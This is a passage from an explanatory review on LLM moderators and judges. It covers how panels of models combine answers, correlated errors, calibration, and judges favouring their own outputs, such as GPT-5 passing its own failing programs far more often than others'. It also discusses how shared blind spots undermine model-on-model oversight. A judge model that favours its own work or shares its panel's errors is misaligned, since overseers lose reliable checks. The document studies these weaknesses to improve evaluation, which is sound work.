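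Most real panels are probably somewhere in between. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, cite a standard result for sources with normally distributed errors: if the errors have correlation $\rho$, then $k$ sources are worth

$$\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Three sources with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 1.5. Applied to the example, which is only an approximation because these answers are yes or no, this gives odds of $4^{1.5} = 8$ to 1, or 0.89. So the three identical statements of 0.8 could justify anything from 0.8 to 0.985, and the text of the answers may contain nothing to settle which.

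Double counting also gives minority answers too little weight. Suppose two members support a claim at 0.8 and a third gives it 0.2. If their errors are independent, the third cancels one of the other two, and the claim stays at 0.8. If the two supporters are effectively one source, the correct figure is 0.5. A moderator that treats the two as independent will probably side with the majority when it should leave the question open.

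Economists call this mistake correlation neglect. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models a person who treats an AI system's signal as independent of their own, and so mistakes agreement for independent corroboration. This assumption does no harm when the two signals are independent.

The statistical theory behind the example is older than language models. Morris (1974), in *Decision Analysis Expert Use*, presented the first fully Bayesian theory of a decision-maker who consults experts. In such a theory the experts' opinions are data, and the decision-maker uses them to update a prior belief. For a true-or-false claim with opinions $a_1, \dots, a_n$,

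$$\frac{P(\text{true} \mid a_1, \dots, a_n)}{P(\text{false} \mid a_1, \dots, a_n)} = \frac{P(\text{true})}{P(\text{false})} \times \frac{P(a_1, \dots, a_n \mid \text{true})}{P(a_1, \dots, a_n \mid \text{false})}$$

*Combining Expert Judgments*, which builds on Morris's framework, proves that a decision-maker with one calibrated expert should multiply the expert's probability assessment of a continuous quantity by their own prior assessment. With several experts, the last fraction involves all of them at once. It splits into a product of separate terms, like the three fours above, only if the experts' opinions are independent once we know whether the claim is true. Otherwise the decision-maker needs to know how often the experts are wrong together.

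Genest and Zidek (1986), in *Combining Probability Distributions*, reviewed the large literature on this problem, covering both how a decision-maker uses experts and how a group forms a consensus. Statisticians sometimes call the outside decision-maker "supra Bayesian". *Methods for Combining Experts' Probability Assessments* contrasts the supra-Bayesian approach with a linear opinion pool, which takes a weighted average of the experts' probabilities. A moderator is in the supra-Bayesian position because it takes in the panel's outputs and produces its own. It usually lacks the joint record of the panel's successes and failures, so it has to guess the part of the formula that matters most.

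### Whether current models double count

Shao and colleagues tested how well models do this updating when they have all the information they need. Each problem had a hidden yes-or-no fact and two sources that issued three reports each. Every report had a 65% chance of being right, and the prompt specified how strongly reports from the same source shared their errors, from not at all to completely. A program could therefore calculate the exact probability for each of the 2,976 problems. The study tests the arithmetic of moderation with short artificial reports, so it provides little evidence about how a model would judge a real panel's arguments.

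Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol came within 0.001 of the exact answer on all but one or two problems each. Claude Haiku 5.5 gave repeated reports too much weight. When a source's three reports were pure copies and should have counted as one, Haiku weighted them as 2.9 reports. From even odds, that would raise the probability to about 0.86 instead of the correct 0.65. GPT-6 Luna made the opposite mistake and stayed too close to the starting odds. Haiku and Luna ran with reasoning turned off while Opus and Sol used some, which may account for part of the difference.

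Instructing the moderator to count each source only once does not reliably reduce its error. Opus and Sol followed this instruction exactly, and it made them worse whenever the reports were less than fully dependent. When the reports were independent, their average squared error rose from almost nothing to 0.044 because they discarded good evidence. With Haiku, the instruction reduced the error by 0.030 when the reports were copies and increased it by about the same amount when they were independent. To decide whether to include the instruction, whoever writes the prompt would need to know how the moderator behaves without it and how dependent the panel's reports are.

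In a follow-up run on 998 of the problems, Shao and colleagues withheld the exact parameters and described the dependence only in words. Opus then matched the full-information answer on 319 problems and Sol on 435, whereas both had previously matched it on all 998. Some of that loss was inevitable, since the correct calculation requires the missing numbers. But a real moderator has even less information, because nobody tells it how much its panel's errors overlap.

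*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that most models heavily discount exact repeats of a message. But panel members rarely repeat one another word for word, and two models that learned the same misconception will each explain it differently. The same paper warns that three agents with a common model family, document collection or tool may supply much less independent information than three separate messages suggest. *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a related weakness in tasks adapted from psychology. Most of the models preferred whichever option had more positive statements about it, treating the amount of evidence as its strength, and they inferred unsupported relationships more often than human participants did.

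### Averaging makes the opposite mistake

A cautious moderator might average the panel's probabilities. In the example with three members at 0.8, the average is 0.8, which is correct if the members are copies and far too low if they are independent. Ranjan and Gneiting (2010) showed in *Combining probability forecasts* that any non-trivial weighted average of distinct calibrated forecasts is uncalibrated. It also lacks sharpness, meaning that it stays too far from 0 and 1.

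An example with two members shows why. Suppose the claim starts at even odds, and each member is independent, calibrated and always gives it a probability of either 0.8 or 0.2.

| The two forecasts | Average | Correct probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 and 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.06 |

The average is right only when the members disagree. They agree 68% of the time, and the average is then 14 points too close to the middle, which gives an ECE of 9.6 even though both members have an ECE of zero. *Trimmed Opinion Pools and the Crowd's Calibration Problem* (2014) notes that this underconfidence tends to grow as the forecasters become more diverse. People usually build panels from rival companies' models to get diversity, so averaging would waste much of the benefit.

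The final answer can therefore inherit either overconfidence or underconfidence from the moderator. A moderator that multiplies dependent opinions is overconfident, and one that averages independent opinions is underconfident. A language model doesn't explicitly apply either rule, and different models can err in opposite directions on the same evidence, as Haiku and Luna did. In a written report, underconfidence appears as hedging. The council that kept qualifying its advice on journalists' insurance may have been an example, but we can't tell whether its doubts were excessive without knowing the correct answer about the insurers.

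### What studies of judges found

Most measurements of confidence in this area are of judges, single models that compare or check answers without a panel. These measurements are relevant because a moderator does similar work, but a moderator can also use the panel's answers.

Tian, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, gave 14 models 350 pairs of answers from JudgeBench, in which one answer in each pair is correct and the other is subtly wrong. Each model chose an answer and stated its confidence from 0 to 100. The ECE ranged from 11.8 for Qwen3-235B to 74.2 for Mistral-Nemo, with Claude Sonnet 4 at 18.0 and GPT-4o at 39.3, and Tian and colleagues conclude that most of the models were overconfident. Some of the figures look too bad to accept without question. Four models scored well below the 50% expected from guessing, so either the subtle errors systematically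 misled them or the scoring penalized something else, such as a verdict that changed with the order of the answers.

A common alternative to asking a judge for a confidence number is to ask it the same question ten times and count its votes. This raised the ECE for nine of the 14 models, probably because a model that makes the same mistake every time gets a confidence of 100%. Radharapu and colleagues found that the method made Llama judges overconfident but some Qwen judges underconfident.

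A judge's token probabilities, which are the probabilities it assigned to the word "yes" or "no" as it wrote its verdict, aren't necessarily more trustworthy than its own statements. Qi and colleagues found that when GPT-4.1-mini gave its verdict as part of a structured output, at least 99.4% of these probabilities were above 0.999, so they barely distinguished safe verdicts from doubtful ones. With three Qwen3.5 models, the AUROC was between 0.32 and 0.49, meaning that wrong verdicts tended to have slightly higher probabilities than correct ones. Fitting an increasing curve to the probabilities can't fix this, because it doesn't change their order. Many developers also can't see these probabilities. As of March 2026, Anthropic didn't provide them for any Claude model, and OpenAI hid them when its models were reasoning.

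The results from Radharapu and colleagues also show how much a calibration score depends on the test. The researchers measured the stated confidence of six Llama and Qwen judges on JudgeBench, which is hard, and on RewardBench, which is easier.

| Source of confidence | ECE on JudgeBench | ECE on RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| The judge's own statement | 10.7 to 26.3 | 0.7 to 7.8 |
| Linear probe | 4.8 to 13.5 | 6.7 to 19.0 |

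One of the judges, a fine-tuned Llama 8B, had both the best score in the table (0.7) and the worst (26.3). It looked well calibrated on the easy test because its confidence was high and nearly every verdict was correct. A developer who checked only the easy test would have chosen this model for its calibration.

The linear probe is a small statistical model that Radharapu and colleagues trained to predict from a judge's internal activations whether its verdict is correct. The probe was better than the judge's own statement on the hard test for all six judges, but worse on the easy one, where it was too cautious. It needs labelled verdicts, and it can't be used with most commercial models because it also needs access to the judge's internals.

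### Direct measurements of moderators

Tian and colleagues also ran one of the few experiments that measure a moderator's calibration directly. A panel of models judged the JudgeBench pairs. Another model, which they call a fuser, then read the panel's verdicts, confidence scores and explanations and gave its own verdict and confidence score. They instructed the fuser to note the panel's scores but concentrate on the quality of the explanations. They tried 12 models as the fuser, some of which appear below.

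| Model | ECE judging alone | ECE as moderator | Accuracy as moderator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 11.8 | 6.4 | 86.3% |
| o3-mini | 16.0 | 8.2 | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 18.0 | 9.1 | 81.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 26.4 | 14.9 | 80.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 12.1 | 21.4 | 68.6% |
| Mistral-Nemo | 74.2 | 20.5 | 67.4% |
| GPT-4o | 39.3 | 44.1 | 49.7% |
| Majority vote, no moderator | – | 10.8 | 80.0% |

With the panel held constant, the ECE of the final answer varied from 6.4 to 44.1 depending on the moderator, which strongly supports the claim that a moderator can worsen a panel's calibration. Eight of the 12 moderators were worse calibrated than a plain majority vote, and only two were better calibrated than a vote that gave more weight to confident members. GPT-4.1 was exactly as accurate as the majority vote, so its extra four points of calibration error came entirely from its confidence.

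It is less clear how much of a moderator's own miscalibration carries over to the final answer. Reading the panel's outputs helped 10 of the 12 models, and it helped Mistral-Nemo a great deal. Models that were poorly calibrated alone still tended to be poorly calibrated as moderators, with a rank correlation of about 0.66 across the 12. DeepSeek-R1 is the main exception. It was one of the best-calibrated judges, but as a moderator it was less accurate and nearly twice as miscalibrated as it had been alone. A developer therefore can't rely on a judge benchmark to predict how well a model will moderate.

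Much of the variation comes from cases where the moderator overruled the majority. Both moderators were given the same explanations, but Qwen3-235B overruled the majority 46 times and was right in 34 of those cases, while GPT-4o did so 118 times and was right in 6.

Adding a moderator's accuracy to its ECE roughly estimates its average stated confidence. The sum equals that average if the model is overconfident at every confidence level, and is otherwise an upper limit. It is 93.8% for GPT-4o, 92.7% for Qwen3-235B, and between 87% and 95% for all 12 moderators, while their accuracy ranged from 50% to 86%. So the moderators seem to have stated similarly high confidence regardless of their accuracy, and their ECE differed mostly because their accuracy did.

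These models date from 2024 and 2025, and the near-perfect arithmetic of Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol suggests that the best current moderators could combine stated probabilities much better. They would still need to judge each answer correctly. The fine-tuned Llama judge's results suggest that a moderator's confidence can stay around 90% while its accuracy changes from one subject to another. If so, users will get the least warning in the subjects where it is least accurate.

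## Errors the moderator shares with the panel, and its preference for its own answers

Suppose that in Comfy's review system GPT reports a real bug, the Claude reviewer passes the same lines as correct, and the moderator, also a Claude model, drops GPT's report. This may be a *shared error*, where the moderator misread the code the same way the Claude reviewer did and would have dropped the report whoever had written the other reviews. Or it may be *self-preference*, where the moderator could have recognised the bug but gave the Claude review too much credit because the text resembled its own.

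Shared errors and self-preference have different remedies. Hiding who wrote each review might reduce self-preference, but it does not correct errors the moderator shares with the panel, which can also occur when the models come from rival companies. The two problems are also hard to tell apart in data, and some of what researchers have reported as self-preference is probably shared error.

### How often models are wrong together

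Score a model 1 on each question it gets wrong and 0 on each question it gets right. If two models are wrong on shares $p_1$ and $p_2$ of the questions, and both are wrong on a share $p_{12}$, the correlation between their errors is

$$\rho = \frac{p_{12} - p_1 p_2}{\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}}$$

The correlation is 0 if the models are wrong together only as often as expected by chance. Two models that are each wrong on 30% of questions would both be wrong on 9% by chance. With a correlation of 0.391, they would both be wrong on about 17%, so when the first model is wrong, the second is also wrong 57% of the time instead of 30%. If the second model is the moderator, it would itself have answered incorrectly most of the questions where the first model needs correcting.

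The formula behind the double-counting example also gives a panel's *effective number of votes*, $n/(1+(n-1)\rho)$, where $\rho$ is now the average over all pairs. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied it to nine models from seven families. Each of 1,000 items had two sentences, and the models decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was whichever one most of 100 people had chosen. The average correlation was 0.391, which gives

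$$\frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} \approx 2.18$$

Adding more models with the same correlation could never raise this above $1/0.391$, or about 2.6.

All nine models were wrong on 51 items (5.1%), whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. The nine agreed on 319 items and were right on 290 of them, so on the other 29 they all chose the same wrong answer. A moderator would find no disagreement to investigate in those 29 cases. It would have to reject a unanimous answer using only its own knowledge, which may well contain the same error.

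Some of these errors may be defensible readings of ambiguous sentences, but the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed. It was worth 1.99 on RewardBench, where each question has a fixed correct choice between two answers. Step-by-step reasoning made the models' errors slightly more alike, which lowered the original figure from 2.18 to 1.94.

Kohli also compared the panel's majority vote with its best member, and with a simulation in which the models kept their individual error patterns but failed independently.

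| Test | Majority vote | Best single model | Vote if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (the 1,000 items above) | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The best model is easy to identify once the results are known, but a user might not have picked it beforehand. Still, the vote was much less accurate than a vote among nine independent opinions should be, and weighting the models by their accuracy barely helped.

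Other subjects show much the same pattern. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with typically 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Three forecasters with a correlation of 0.77 are worth about 1.2 independent ones. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, because a surprising outcome makes all sensible forecasters wrong in the same direction.

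Checking with other models seems especially likely to miss a judge's confident mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) counted 84 cases in which a judging model called Decider was confident and wrong. In 73 of them, the median verdict of three language models was the same wrong answer.

### Taking the moderator from another company

One precaution is to use a moderator from a company with no model on the panel, as Wu and colleagues did when they had Grok moderate GPT, Gemini and Claude. This probably reduces shared errors, but less than one might hope.

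In *SynthAVE*, Scarinci, Negri and colleagues (2026) had seven models, each from a different family, check whether product descriptions supported particular claims, such as that a laptop stand is silver. Each model used three different prompts, making 21 judges. Errors had a correlation of 0.53 between judges using the same model and 0.34 between judges using different models. With an overall average correlation of 0.36, the 21 judges are worth about 2.6 independent votes.

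Kohli's panel included two pairs of different models from the same company, and their errors had a correlation of about 0.44, against 0.39 for models from different companies. But the three pairs with the most strongly correlated errors were all from different companies, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro highest at 0.60. Replacing a moderator that is also on the panel with another company's model might therefore lower the correlation from around a half to somewhat over a third, but it could also raise it, so a developer would have to measure the particular pair.

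A panel with few effective votes can still be useful. The 21 judges together scored about 95%, while the best single judge scored 92.1%. Kohli found the opposite on most tests. However, Scarinci and colleagues accepted 88.9% of their reference labels without human review because the panel's vote matched a label that the software had generated. An expert audit implies that wrong labels in this accepted group make up about 2% of all labels, and each one counts as a success for the panel. These errors could explain a good part of the panel's three-point lead.

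The worry that rival models share errors dates mostly from two studies in 2025. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, which is slightly different from $\rho$. Across 71 models on one leaderboard, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if models chose randomly among the wrong options. Across 349 models on another, it happened 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice. One model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

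Kim and colleagues then estimated what makes two models err alike. On the first leaderboard, coming from the same company added 2.2 percentage points to the rate of matching errors. The rate rose by about 13.5 points if both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average. On the second leaderboard, the company effect was 6.6 points and the accuracy effect was 5. Part of the accuracy effect may arise because good models fail mainly on questions with a tempting wrong option or an incorrect answer key. Either way, two strong models from different companies can have very similar weaknesses, and developers tend to choose strong models for panels and moderators.

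Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) also found in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that errors become more alike as models improve. Their measure of similarity subtracts the agreement expected from two models' accuracy alone, and it counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement. They had nine judge models mark free-text answers from 39 models without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B passed 71% of the answers from its small relative Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the small Qwen model was less accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions (41%, against 51% for the Llama model).

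Goel and colleagues found that all nine judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after controlling for accuracy (the remaining correlations were between 0.35 and 0.65). They call this affinity bias, after the tendency of interviewers to prefer candidates like themselves. But a judge that makes the same mistakes as a model will mark those mistakes as correct even if it has no preference for the model's answers, so shared errors could explain the whole result.

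### When the moderator overrules the majority

A direct test of these worries is to let a model overrule a panel's majority and count how often it is right. *Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test with three models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5) on 1,754 questions about mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions. The models answered separately and then debated for two rounds. After the debate, they were split two to one on 686 questions, and the dissenter was right on 175 of those. A majority vote scored 74.3%, while siding with the dissenter only when it was right would have scored 84.3%.

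GPT-4o then read the debates as arbiter and gave its own rulings. It corrected 70 wrong majority answers but overturned 94 right ones, which left accuracy 1.37 percentage points lower than the majority vote alone.

He and colleagues explain this by blind spots that GPT-4o shares with the debaters, one of which is a smaller model from its own family. They did not measure those blind spots, though, and another possible explanation is that GPT-4o overturned majorities too readily. It overturned 40% of the wrong majorities and only 18% of the right ones, so it had some ability to tell them apart. But the dissenter was wrong nearly three times as often as it was right, so to break even GPT-4o had to be 2.9 times as likely to overturn a wrong majority as a right one. It was only 2.2 times as likely. A more cautious arbiter with the same knowledge might have helped.

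The paper's own method gives some support to this reading, because it shows that the debates contained usable evidence about when the majority was wrong. Minority Sentinel is a small statistical classifier that learns from labelled debates when to side with the dissenter. It uses signs such as who changed position, who brought new arguments and how often the debaters endorsed each other's reasoning. It corrected 39 majorities and wrongly overturned 9, a gain of 1.71 points. He and colleagues chose its threshold separately for each of the six question sets, which inflates the result, and the best single threshold gave a gain of 1.08 points. Some of the classifier's inputs were GPT-4o's assessments of the arguments, but without them it still gained 1.43 points.

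GPT-4o dates from 2024 and was the least accurate of the 12 moderators that Tian and colleagues tested, so it is a poor guide to what a current model would do. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) tested a model judge on cases where at least one panel member had the correct answer, with slightly more encouraging results.

| Problems | Judge correct when the majority was right | Judge correct when the majority was wrong |
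|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 89.6% | 6.7% |
| Competition mathematics (AMC) | 83.3% | 72.7% |

On the school problems, the judge rejected about one in ten correct majority answers and accepted only one in fifteen correct minority answers, so counting votes would have worked better. On the competition problems, it accepted 72.7% of the correct minority answers, though that may be only 8 out of 11. The paper's proposed method, which examines the points where the panel's lines of reasoning diverge, accepted 65% of the correct minority answers on the school problems, so a lack of evidence in the answers probably doesn't explain the judge's failure there.

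There doesn't seem to be a published count of this kind for any leading model of late 2026. Gemini 3.1 Pro recovered 41% of the outvoted correct answers for PoTRE, almost the same share as GPT-4o, though on much harder questions. That figure leaves out any correct majorities that Gemini overturned.

### Measuring self-preference

The simplest measure of self-preference is how often a judge picks its own answer over someone else's. This also counts the times when its own answer really is better, so a strong model would look biased even if it judged perfectly. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, subtract the preference that the judge's answer deserves. Let $\delta$ be the amount by which the judge's own answer is better than its rival's, and $b$ its bias towards its own answer. With $\sigma$ as the function that turns a score into a probability, the bias is the average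 of

$$\sigma(\delta + b) - \sigma(\delta)$$

The first term is how often the judge picks its own answer, and the second is how often an unbiased judge would.

Comparing a model's preferences with those of outside judges can reverse a conclusion about whether it favors its own answers. Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own answers to those of Llama-3.1-70B 52.3% of the time, while Llama preferred Qwen's answers 50.0% of the time, which makes Qwen look slightly biased. But three outside judges preferred Qwen's answers 54.5% of the time, so by their standard Qwen underrated its own answers. That standard is imperfect, because the judges were also language models and agreed with human annotators on 74 of 100 pairs.

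Tasks with checkable answers avoid this difficulty. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, had 12 models check one another's work, and their own, against lists of yes-or-no requirements. On IFEval the requirements were simple instructions, such as avoiding commas. On LiveCodeBench they were 5,685 tests that a program should pass. Software could establish the correct verdict in both cases. The researchers looked only at requirements that an output had failed, and calculated

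$$R = \frac{\text{share of its own failures that the judge passes}}{\text{average share of unrelated models' failures that it passes}}$$

A judge that is equally lenient with everyone has $R = 1$.

On IFEval, 11 of the 12 judges had ratios above 1, but only two were clearly above 1 and none exceeded 1.5. On LiveCodeBench, the ratio was 1.78 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 5.97 for OpenAI's open model GPT-oss-120B and 20.15 for GPT-5. GPT-5 was also the most accurate judge in the study, with 97% of its verdicts correct, but it was far more likely to make mistakes about its own programs.

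Difficulty explains some of the effect but not most of it. To test whether GPT-5's failures are subtler than other models' and would fool any judge, Pombal and colleagues grouped the programs by how often all 12 judges assessed them correctly. GPT-5's ratio was still between 7 and 15 in three of the four groups, and it fell to zero in the easiest one.

The rest may come from repeated misunderstandings rather than favouritism. A program often fails a test because its author misunderstood the problem. If GPT-5 wrote the program and misunderstands the problem again as a judge, it will pass the program, as it would another model's program with the same flaw. GPT-5 was also nearly 12 times as likely to pass failing programs by GPT-oss-120B as those by unrelated models, and GPT-oss-120B was more lenient towards GPT-5's programs (8.95) than towards its own. Shared misunderstandings within a model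 family would easily produce this pattern.

There is some evidence that recognition matters too. Pombal and colleagues asked nine of the judges whether they had written each output. On LiveCodeBench, the ratio was 1.88 for outputs that a judge correctly identified as its own and 0.72 for its own outputs that it didn't recognize. On IFEval, self-preference was much stronger when a judge chose between two answers than when it checked one answer against a list. This is a problem for moderators, which usually read the panel's answers side by side.

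### When the stronger model is right

Defenders of model judges reply that strong models often prefer their own answers because those answers are correct. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 11 judges on mathematics, factual questions and programming. Each judge compared its own answer with another model's, without names and in both orders. The results largely supported the defenders. When exactly one of the two answers to a mathematics problem was right and Qwen2.5-72B chose its own, its answer was correct 96.6% of the time.

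But when its own answer was wrong and the other one right, it still chose its own 86% of the time. The two figures are compatible because a strong model is seldom the one that is wrong. Suppose, hypothetically, that there are 100 questions on which either the moderator or a rival is correct, but not both. The moderator is right on 90 and chooses its own answer on all of them, and it also chooses its own answer on 86% of the other 10. It then chooses its own answer 98.6 times and is correct in 91% of those cases. Yet it accepts only 1.4 of the rival's 10 correct answers, which are the whole reason for consulting a rival.

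The 86% figure has the same ambiguity as GPT-5's ratio, since a model that found an argument convincing when it wrote it may find it convincing again. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) tries to separate favouritism from difficulty in judging by using models of similar ability to the judge as a baseline. On the same collection of mathematics problems, this removed 98.8% of the measured self-preference on average, so most of the apparent favouritism there was difficulty in judging. On MMLU, a broad set of multiple-choice questions, a clear preference remained for seven of the 11 models. Self-preference is therefore real for some models and tasks, but raw measurements can greatly overstate it.

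Longer reasoning before the verdict may help. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that it made models less likely to choose their own wrong answers. Pombal and colleagues found no such reduction on IFEval. When Claude Sonnet reasoned more, its accuracy rose from 84% to 92%, but its ratio also rose, from 0.98 to about 1.6, with wide uncertainty around both ratios.

### What a committee removes

If other judges don't share a judge's preference for its own answers, they should be able to outvote it. Pombal and colleagues tested a committee of the largest judge from each of five families, which decided each verdict by majority vote. The table compares each member's ratio for its own programs on LiveCodeBench with the committee's ratio for the same programs.

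| Author of the programs | Judging its own work | Five-family committee |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.15 | 4.18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.78 | 1.29 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.34 | 0.48 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.03 | 0.41 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 0.83 | 0.95 |

The committee removed most of GPT-5's advantage, but it was still four times as likely to pass a failure by GPT-5 as one by an unrelated model. GPT-5 had only one of the five votes, so at least two judges from other families must have backed every such mistake. Some of GPT-5's errors are presumably so subtle that any judge would miss them. Shared errors also contribute. On requirements that every model's output had failed, the five judges agreed more than they would have by chance, so they tended to pass the same failures.

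On IFEval, the committee did not significantly change any member's ratio. There was less bias to remove, and the estimates were imprecise (GPT-5's ratio fell from 1.47 to 1.10, with a wide margin of error).

HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, has no objective answers, so Pombal and colleagues used the majority vote of a similar committee as the reference, with GPT-oss-120B in place of GPT-5. GPT-5 rated its own answers about 4 points too high on a 100-point scale, after allowing for its general leniency, and the small Gemma model rated its own nearly 11 points too high. These are probably underestimates for some models because the committee includes a member of every family. When they removed each judge's family from the reference, GPT-5's ratio on this test rose from 1.54 to 1.67.

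A system with a single moderator gets none of this protection, however many families its panel includes.

### Hiding the names

Anonymous ranking, as in Karpathy's LLM Council and the ophthalmology councils, prevents a model from favouring an answer because of its label. But the judges in the experiments by Chen, Wei and colleagues also saw no names on the answers, and several still strongly preferred their own wrong ones.

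Style is one possible reason models prefer their own answers. In an experiment in *Beyond the Surface*, DeepSeek-V3 rewrote both models' answers in the same style before the judges compared them. With an "attractive" style, the bias of Llama-3.1-8B fell from 18.7 to 7.2 percentage points, and that of the 70B version from 3.3 to 1.4. The rewriting changed the meaning very little, so the judges had apparently been responding to wording. A moderated system could also rewrite answers this way, but that would add a step in which a model might damage a correct answer.

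It is less clear that models can recognise their own text. *Know Thyself?* (2025) reports that the ten models it tested mostly could not. *Style, Not Self* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about computer code, where surface cues explained any success the models had. An earlier version of its prompt listed the possible authors in the same order as the programs, and most judges scored 86% to 99% from the order alone. A council could make the same mistake if it removed the names from the answers but listed the panel's members in the same order elsewhere in the prompt.

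Newer models may be better at identifying who wrote a text. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (November 2026) reports that they can do so from a single text. If so, removing names from the answers will protect less against bias as moderators improve. A moderator can also be biased without identifying the author, because it may favor answers in a familiar style.

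### A moderator that reads its own answer

In many working systems, one of the panel's answers comes from the moderator itself or a closely related model. Each ophthalmology council had one of its own members as chair. *pAI/MSc* (2026) describes a research system in which Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro each write a draft and criticise the other drafts, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 then combines the drafts into one text. Sonnet must settle disagreements and give its reasons, but the design includes no check on whether it settles them in Opus's favour too often.

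No published study seems to have measured how much of its own answer a moderator keeps when it merges several. The nearest evidence comes from debates, where models see the others' answers and may then revise their own. In *When Identity Skews Debate*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) found that models deferred too much to their peers far more often than they held too firmly to their own earlier answers. Removing the labels that marked answers as "self" or "peer" reduced both tendencies.

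A moderator that knows which answer is its own might give it up too easily, while one that reads the answers anonymously might favour its own for its style or reasoning. To test this, researchers could choose questions on which the moderator's own answer contains a known mistake, and have it merge the panel's answers twice, once with the mistake in the moderator's original wording and once with the mistake restated by an unrelated model. If the mistake stayed in the merged answer equally often in both runs, the cause would be a shared error. If it stayed more often in the original wording, the difference would measure self-preference.

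## Why a model judges poorly where it cannot answer

Suppose a moderator picks the correct one of two answers 90% of the time in most subjects but only 50% of the time in tax law, which is no better than chance. If 5% of the test questions are about tax law, its average is 88%, and a developer who sees only that average has no reason to suspect a problem. A *blind spot* is a domain where the moderator performs far below its average, here by 38 points.

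The most likely cause is that the moderator lacks knowledge of the subject. It has no answer key, so it may have to work out the answer itself before it can judge whether another model's answer is correct. How well it judges in a domain would then depend on its *competence* there, meaning the share of questions it would answer correctly by itself.

### A judge that solves the question first

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Competence, Not Accuracy*, turn this idea into a formula. (They are not the Chen and Wei who studied judges' preference for their own wrong answers.) Their theory covers questions with a single correct answer, judged without a rubric or outside evidence. It makes three assumptions:

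1. The judge works out its own answer, which is right with probability $c$, its competence, whatever answer it is judging.
2. When the judge's own answer is wrong, it is equally likely to be any of the wrong answers.
3. The judge passes an answer that matches its own and fails any other.

A correct answer therefore passes with probability $c$. Let $\rho$ be the probability that a wrong answer passes because the judge's own answer coincides with it. (This $\rho$ is a rate of coincidence, not the correlation of the previous section, though shared errors raise both.) Given one correct answer and one wrong one, the judge passes only the correct one with probability $c(1-\rho)$. It gives both the same verdict, a tie that AUROC counts as half, with probability $c\rho + (1-c)(1-\rho)$. So

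$$\text{AUROC} = c(1-\rho) + \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[c\rho + (1-c)(1-\rho)\bigr] = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 + c - \rho)$$

The second assumption determines $\rho$. With $m$ possible answers, the judge is wrong with probability $1-c$ and then lands on one particular wrong answer one time in $m-1$, which gives $\rho = (1-c)/(m-1)$. These are some results for questions with four options:

| Judge | $c$ | $\rho$ | AUROC |
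|---|---|---|---|
| Errors spread evenly | 0.60 | 0.133 | 0.733 |
| Repeats the wrong answer whenever it errs | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Guesses | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Weaker, and repeats the wrong answer whenever it errs | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

The last judge answers correctly more often than a guesser would, yet it ranks wrong answers above correct ones more than half the time. Competence above $1/m$ is therefore necessary for useful judgement but not sufficient.

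Real judges probably do worse than the even-spread figure because language models share errors, so the figure is best read as an upper limit. In one part of *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, three language models repeated another judge's mistakes in 55.8% of their verdicts, about twice the 27.5% expected by chance. For free-text questions, which have countless possible wrong answers, the limit rises to $(1+c)/2$, or 0.8 for a competence of 0.6. But a common misconception can lead two models to the same wrong answer on these questions too.

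### How well the formula holds up

Chen and colleagues tested the formula on answers by Claude Haiku while an optimisation program gradually rewrote Haiku's instructions. Judges scored the answers, but their scores did not affect the optimisation. The questions covered research mathematics (five options), facts (free text) and graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond, four options). To measure each judge's competence, the researchers had it answer the questions itself and counted unfinished attempts as wrong.

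| Questions | Judge | Competence | Upper limit on AUROC | Observed AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research mathematics | Claude Sonnet | 0.267 | 0.542 | 0.489 |
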